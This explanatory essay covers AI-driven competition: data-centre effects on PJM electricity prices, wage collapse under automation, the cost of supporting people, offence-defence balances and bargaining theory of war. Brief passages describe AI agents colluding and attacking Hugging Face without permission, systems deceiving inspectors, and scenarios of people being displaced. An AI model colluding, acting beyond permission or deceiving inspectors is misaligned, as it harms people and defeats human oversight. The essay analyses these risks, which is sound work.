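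The effects are clearest in the area served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid for 13 states and Washington, DC. In capacity auctions, PJM pays power stations to be available during peak demand in a later year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26, and it has hit a legal limit in every auction since. The latest auction, in July 2026, ended at $325. *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* (Hammer) reports that the price would have reached $554.72 without the limit. S&P Global (2026) reports that PJM still ended up 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for reliability.

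PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Their share was 38% in the latest auction, according to Utility Dive. The monitor calculates these figures by rerunning each auction without the data centres, so they depend on its model.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for data centres that didn't exist yet. Households can therefore pay more because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and consumer advocates asked PJM in November to postpone its December auction until it had cut data centres from the forecast.

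Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. Between January and July 2026, the total wholesale cost in PJM was $116.53 per megawatt-hour, up 46% from $79.57 a year earlier. Utility Dive (2026) reports that data centres accounted for $10.48 of this, or 9%, through the capacity market. They were already adding to costs in summer 2025, so their effect on capacity costs explains less than 28% of the increase. But the estimate leaves out their effect on energy prices and the cost of power lines, so their full contribution is probably larger.

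The sums are still modest for a single household. PhillyVoice's *Some PECO electric bills could increase on Dec. 1* (2026) reports that PECO, a utility in Philadelphia, expected the average bill to rise by $8.91 a month, or 5.36%, on 1 December 2026. PECO blamed growing demand, power station closures, and higher energy and capacity costs, but didn't say how much of the increase came from data centres. In Illinois, customers of the two main utilities pay 29% to 50% more for their electricity supply than two years ago, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), which attributes most of the increase to record prices in capacity auctions.

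Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas economists Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate in *Processing Power* that data centres had raised US wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% by 2025, and by 15.0% in northern Virginia, where many of them stand. They expect the national figure to reach 12.3% by 2028. Wholesale power makes up about half of a household's electricity price, so the 6.9% rise adds roughly 3% to 4% to a household's bill. About half of the extra money paid to generators goes to power stations that would have run anyway and now earn more for the same electricity. In *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026) estimate that the boom could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to American inflation in 2030.

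### Why some studies find lower bills

Data centres can also make electricity cheaper. A power line costs about the same however much electricity flows through it, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share of the cost. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that works closely with electricity companies, finds that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5%.

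Developers may choose places where power is already cheap, which would make data centres' effect on electricity prices look better than it is. EPRI's researchers tried to avoid this problem by using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. The plan helps predict where data centres are, but it should have little effect on today's electricity prices except through data centres, once the researchers account for population and economic activity.

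The study covers data centres built between 2015 and 2024, before PJM's first very expensive capacity year began in June 2025, so EPRI and the market monitor could both be right. Data centres that use spare capacity share its cost, while those that arrive during a shortage bid up the price. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) also mentions that PJM was an exception in Lawrence Berkeley's research, and cites a Georgia Tech paper that found that prices rose slightly on average after a county got its first data centre.

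Electricity supply can also grow to meet demand. Texas set new records for electricity demand in the summer of 2026, but prices stayed low and stable because the state had added a lot of solar power and battery storage, according to *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026). This is evidence against treating electricity as a fixed resource like land.

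Building new power stations is harder in PJM's territory. PJM expects peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts in 2030. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, warns that obstacles outside the market keep new power stations from coming online fast enough. High prices can't attract new supply if finished solar farms have to wait years for a grid connection.

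Memory chips are another example. Manufacturers can make memory for AI servers or for phones and home computers, and the AI boom has made servers the more attractive market. In December 2025, the American manufacturer Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. Consumers can still buy memory from other companies, but they compete with data centres for the supply.

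This evidence shows that households can pay more when a richer buyer enters the market before new supply does. It doesn't test the whole argument, because AI hasn't pushed these households' wages down to the cost of running a machine.

### What could stop people being priced out

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence. They think most people will still be vastly better off because they also have income from investments and other sources. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the logic is sound for anyone who owns enough assets.

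How much people would need to have invested to live without wages depends on land and other fixed resources. In Korinek and Suh's simulation without them, capital earns 40% a year after wear and tear once AI does all the work, so $50,000 of investments would pay $20,000 a year. When a fixed resource limits growth, the return falls to 4% in the long run, and the same investments pay $2,000. Much of the remaining income goes to whoever owns the land or minerals. These rates illustrate the model and are not forecasts. People without investments get none of this income in either case, and will find it hard to save once wages have fallen.

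Governments could tax the owners and pay everybody an income. Restrepo suggests this, as well as treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Taxes on wages would raise little by then, so the money would have to come from capital, computing power or land. The payments would also have to keep up with the prices of food and energy. An income of $20,000 a year is worth much less if AI companies bid up land until rents double. A land tax would help because it would raise more money as land values rose.

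A government could also reserve resources directly, for example by setting aside farmland and a block of electricity for people. Restrepo's zone without AI would then work even if land and energy were scarce, since its residents would no longer have to outbid anyone. The reserve would have to guarantee households the electricity itself, because limiting the price is not enough. PJM's price limit saved its customers money in July but left the region short of power.

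People may also keep jobs that customers want a human to do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If society keeps enough of them, wages can go on rising even when machines could do everything. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss a similar "relational sector", where customers pay partly for human contact. Restrepo is sceptical and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. This preference helps workers only if customers have money. If a small group owns most of the capital, other people's wages will depend on how many human musicians, tutors and waiters that group wants to hire.

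Taxes, transfers, reserved resources and laws that keep jobs such as judging for humans all depend on political power. People whose work nobody needs can't pressure a government by going on strike, and a government funded mainly by AI revenue has less reason to listen to them. People who own capital depend less on winning new political battles, but they still need courts that protect small shareholders from large ones. Jobs that exist because customers prefer human company need the least protection, though they may not support very many people. Workers can bargain for a legal share of AI income while employers still need them, but they will have lost that bargaining power if they wait until their wages have collapsed.

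## Whether competitors could afford, and agree, to look after people

Public payments, reserved farmland and protected jobs all cost money. If a competitor that pays for them falls far behind one that doesn't, competition discourages such spending. If the gap is small, what happens to people depends more on what the competitors want.

### What generosity costs a competitor

**Illustration 1: a constant share.** Two competitors reinvest everything they produce, and their resources grow at a rate g. One of them then diverts a share f of its reinvestment to looking after people, so it grows at only (1 − f)g. After t years, its resources as a fraction of its rival's are

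exp(−fgt)

The table uses g = 1 a year, which means that the rival's resources multiply by about 2.7 every year.

| Share diverted | Behind after 3 years | Behind after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 20% | 45% | 86% |

The result depends only on the growth rate multiplied by time (gt), so ten years of growth at this rate have the same effect as 100 years at a tenth of it. A competitor that diverts 1% loses about 0.7% of its relative position each time its rival's resources double, however long the doubling takes.

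**Illustration 2: a fixed cost.** People's basic needs don't have to grow with the economy. If looking after them takes a fixed amount C each year and the competitor starts with resources K, it has (K − C/g)exp(gt) + C/g after t years, while its rival has K exp(gt). The gap settles at a fraction

C/(gK)

of the rival's resources and then stops growing. Since gK is what the competitor produces at the start, the lasting loss is simply the cost of upkeep as a share of its initial output. A competitor that begins by spending 20% of its output on people ends up 20% behind, not 86%.

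Most of this loss comes from the early payments, because that money would have had the longest time to grow. With g = 1, the first year accounts for 63% of the lasting loss and the first three years for 95%. To use invented round numbers, giving 8 billion people $5,000 each a year would cost $40 trillion, or 27% of a $150 trillion world economy. Once the economy had grown a hundredfold, the same payments would take 0.27% of it, but people would need to eat in the meantime.

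The cost also stays fixed only if land and energy prices do. If they rise with the economy, the cost behaves more like a constant share of it. Owners who don't care about other people could also refuse to spend even 0.1%, though the cause would then be indifference rather than competition.

### Postponing the cost

The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that caring about welfare puts a competitor at almost no disadvantage, even over cosmic distances. He imagines two civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

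The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts by waiting to spend on happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. Their probes need extra instructions for what to do on arrival, but a probe already carries so much information that these might slow it by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which matters far less than random differences in the distances between stars.

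Because space is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years can be reached, so the race ends before that tiny handicap makes much difference. In an endless universe, the handicap would eventually decide the outcome. Shulman also expects the Eudaimonians' goals to survive the journey, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors in a way that genes cannot.

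The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic. His paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models settlers who send out "seeds" that found colonies, which then send out seeds of their own. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed places, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. The settlers begin with many values, but the ones at the front are those who travel fastest. At the limit of this competition, an average of only one seed per colony survives to found another. A colony that kept some of its resources for comfort would launch fewer or slower seeds, and its descendants would fall behind. After enough generations, the settlers at the front care mainly about staying there.

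Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes such lives as hard and with few luxuries, though he thinks the settlers could still find value and happiness in them. He doesn't present this as the most likely future, but gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He thinks coordination could prevent it while the region near Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, because that region can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once its growth slows, it can no longer reach the fastest settlers.

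In a reply to Shulman, Hanson accepted that patient settlers could compete as aggressively as everyone else and enjoy their resources later, but he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. The number of generations also matters. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers move in short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas very long journeys would involve only a few.

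Shulman's argument seems right about values, which a competitor can store and act on later. The Eudaimonians, for example, can delay creating happy lives for a billion years without harming anyone. The argument applies much less to people who are already alive, because they would starve if a company or government delayed feeding them for even a year.

### Copying whatever works

A humane competitor may be able to copy a ruthless competitor's winning strategy. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this idea to "flexible influence", meaning resources and power that their holder can later use for any purpose. Under the assumption, if an AI system with its own goals could use some strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. If people and AI systems loyal to them started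 with 90% of the world's resources, they would therefore end up with about 90% of the influence, even if the other 10% belonged to systems that were indifferent to people.

Christiano treats this as an assumption that can fail. People may care less about the distant future than the AI systems they compete with do, and so save less. He thinks this would give the AI systems a one-time advantage without changing the general pattern. People may also hand their resources to an AI system that doesn't share their goals, because it seems like a good idea at the time. Such systems would then control a larger share of the future, even if developers knew how to build loyal ones.

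Wei Dai, another researcher, objected that an AI system which defers to its user must also respect the user's mistakes, so a rival without such a user could plan better and exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that users wouldn't need to choose the strategy themselves. They could tell the system to make money and keep them in control of it, and leave the rest to an AI that knows as much about valuable resources as its rivals do. This works if people give such broad instructions and the system understands them. It doesn't help against rivals that gain influence in ways people couldn't copy and survive, such as ruining food supplies and clean air.

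Andrew Critch, whose "production web" is a story about automated firms that stop serving people, agrees that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worries about the early competition. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them puts efficient business first. That culture becomes more productive and starts to threaten the other, which then copies it. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders, and by the time they want to stop, the group that puts business first is too powerful to stop.

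In the same exchange, Christiano asked why people who value efficiency for its own sake would beat people who want human flourishing but invest just as much. Critch answered that the easiest way to invest in influence is often to copy or buy into the efficient group, which makes that group stronger.

The arithmetic supports Christiano's view if the advantages are as small as Critch suggests. A competitor that gives up 3% of its growth falls to half its rival's size only after the rival has grown about ten-billion-fold. Neglecting people would decide an early scramble only if it brought a large advantage. It could bring one while people's upkeep takes a quarter of output, or if human approval slows every decision. Even then, a competitor that starts ten times as rich as its ruthless rival could divert 20% of its reinvestment for more than 11 years, at g = 1, before the rival caught up.

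### When a rival can attack

In the first illustration, the competitor that diverts 20% is 86% behind after ten years, but almost 3,000 times as rich as when it started. Being behind is tolerable if its property is safe, but it may lose everything if a richer rival can take what it has.

The danger of being behind depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a common way to measure it. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defender that spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

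The next table shows what this means for a competitor whose rival has 100 units of resources and puts 30 into weapons. A competitor that diverted 1% has about 90 units, and one that diverted 20% has about 14.

| Attacker's cost for each unit of defence | Defence needed | Left over from 90 | Left over from 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 80 | 4 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | Cannot defend itself |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | Cannot defend itself |

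Even the much poorer competitor can protect itself and still have a little left for people if attacking takes a lot of resources. When attacking takes few, the richer competitor has to spend two-thirds of its resources on defence before it can look after people, even if it wants to and knows how. Both sides would have more to spend if neither armed.

The balance can shift, however. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that in hacking, and in a simple model of invasions, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. An attacker can concentrate on gaps, so a wall along half of a border has much less than half the value of a complete one. The attacker loses this advantage once the defender can cover the whole border. They think the same may apply to drone swarms, but probably not to missile defence. Since AI in effect multiplies the number of weapons each side can use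 and the number of software flaws it can find, the most dangerous time could again be early, when upkeep is also the heaviest burden.

Researchers disagree about how AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders in hacking. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that automation helps defenders more, because attacks depend on creative deception. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thinks defenders could gain more than attackers but calls this "far from guaranteed", since it depends on AI doing defensive work reliably and on defenders keeping up with new kinds of attack.

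Even if defenders had the advantage in hacking, people might not be safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that each offence-defence balance applies to a particular objective and form of conflict. Protecting a city's water supply may cost more than protecting a data centre, for example. A competitor that only has to keep its computers running could then spend less on defence than one that also has to keep a population alive, and this extra spending adds to the cost of looking after people.

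### Why competitors fight when a deal would be better

Wars destroy things that both sides could have shared. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this makes war between rational states a puzzle, because there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting.

For example, suppose A and B are disputing 100 units a year. A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units a year by fighting. A can therefore expect 50 units a year from a war, and B 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. A theory of war has to explain why the two sides fail to agree on such a split.

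One explanation is private information. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85%. A then expects 75 from a war, but B, which doesn't know about the weapon, will offer at most 70. A could say how strong it is, but a weak A would say the same to get a better deal, so B has little reason to believe it. A could prove its strength by revealing the weapon, but B might then find a defence.

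Two sides that know everything can still go to war if they can't commit to a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60% this year but will fall to 20% next year because B is growing faster. From then on, A can expect at most 30 a year from any deal, since B could get 70 by fighting. By fighting now, A could expect 50 a year for as long as the result lasted. Even if B handed over all 100 units this year, A would do better to fight if it expected the result to last at least four years. B would gladly promise not to use its future strength, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

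Fearon also considers stakes that the two sides can't divide, such as a throne. He finds this the least convincing explanation for war, because the sides could take turns, draw lots or offer something else in return. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. A lottery that gave one side a 60% chance of the throne would be less destructive than a war, but the loser might fight anyway.

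*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies Fearon's two main explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, to AI. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. This is plausible because leading developers keep their best models to themselves, which creates private information, and fast progress can change the balance of power within months. But a rival's lead in AI has to turn into military strength before it justifies an attack, and that may take longer than benchmark scores suggest.

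Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the burden, although he thinks such wars are very important in practice. The same problem could affect competition among AI systems. If the owners of an automated army are safe in bunkers and don't take other people's deaths into account, a war that is terrible for humanity may be a reasonable gamble for them.

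A peaceful deal could also leave people out. In the example, B gets at least 30 because it could expect 30 from fighting. A group that had a 2% chance of winning, and would lose 10 in the fighting either way, would do better to accept nothing than to fight. If two AI powers made such a deal, people with no army, no property and no work that anybody needed would have nothing to bargain with, so they would need one of the powers to represent them.

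### Could AI systems make better deals?

AI systems may be able to solve both of Fearon's problems by reading each other's code. Suppose each developer in the two-developer game hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program before it acts. As before, each side gets 6 if both are careful and 2 if both go fast. A writes: "If the other program is identical to this one, be careful. Otherwise, go fast." If B submits the same program, both are careful and get 6. If B changes a line to cheat, A's program goes fast, and B gets no more than 2. Neither side gains by changing its program, so they don't need a court to enforce the deal.

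Inspecting a system could also reveal its strength without a war. A rising power could show that its successor systems will honour today's agreement, which B couldn't do in the example. And several AI systems could jointly run a system that enforces property rights, so that nobody has to fear falling behind.

Real systems are harder to inspect than a two-line program. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably, and a smarter inspector would have a more complicated system to inspect. A company could also show inspectors one model while running another, or replace an honest model the day after the inspection. Each side would therefore have to monitor the other's computers as well, which might reveal weaknesses an attacker could use. These difficulties may be smaller for some agreements, because checking that a data centre is switched off is easier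 than checking a model's goals.

Better deals among AI systems could also be bad for people. Systems that can trust one another can collude against everybody else, for example by keeping prices high or dividing up farmland that people need. OpenAI's agents worked together without permission when they attacked Hugging Face.

A system that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. A ruthless competitor could threaten to poison a river unless a humane one gives up some territory. The humane competitor can't make an equally effective threat in return, because its rival doesn't care whether people are harmed. It could adopt a firm policy of never giving in, which removes the reason to threaten it, but people will suffer if the rival doesn't believe the policy or carries out the threat anyway.

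Commitments can also come too early. In Fearon's bargaining problem, A and B are dividing 100 units, and both would accept either an even split or one that gives A 70 and B 30. If A irrevocably commits to taking 70 before B has decided anything, B's best response is to accept 30. B has the same reason to commit early to 50. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they fight because their demands add up to 120.

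A commenter in the exchange with Critch described how this might happen with fairly obedient military AI. The systems recommend automatic retaliation after honestly but wrongly assessing it as safe, leaders trust them because they perform well at other tasks, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would give complete and irreversible control to systems that were so bad at predicting a catastrophe. His objection assumes that leaders would test the systems on bargaining and crisis management instead of inferring those skills from general ability.

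Experiments from 2026 give a mixed picture of how AI agents cooperate. In the simulated race by Pham and colleagues, copies of Claude Opus 5 mostly settled, without communicating, on always choosing Safe or always choosing Unsafe, whichever was better for both. But the model played only against itself, so the result doesn't show that it would cooperate with a different model or resist one that exploited it.

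Different models did face each other in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, and none made a concession, though the scoring discouraged concessions. The players couldn't inspect each other's code or sign an enforceable agreement in either experiment, so the results don't test the main reason for expecting AI systems to bargain better than people.

### The conditions for displacement

For competition among obedient AI systems to cost most people the means to live, several conditions have to hold at the same time:

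1. Machines can do nearly all the work that employers, governments and armies now need people to do.
2. Most people have no secure claim on what the machines produce, through ownership or public payments.
3. Looking after people costs a competitor a large share of its resources, either because upkeep is expensive early on or because its price rises with the economy.
4. A competitor that falls behind by that much loses its independence, because attack is cheap or because unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first.
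5. No government or agreement makes every competitor bear the cost, or the competitors' agreement leaves people out.
6. All this lasts long enough to do irreversible harm, and people who see it coming can't stop it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the six conditions had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be 12%. At 90% each, the chance would be 53%. The conditions also affect one another. For example, an arms race makes agreement harder and leaves less money for people's upkeep.

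Smaller losses require fewer of these conditions, and the first two are enough for most people to lose their income. People could live comfortably and still lose their influence if competitors can afford to look after them but have no reason to listen to them. A rule that made every competitor pay the same share towards supporting people would weaken the fifth condition, even if that support remained expensive, because no competitor would fall behind its rivals by paying.
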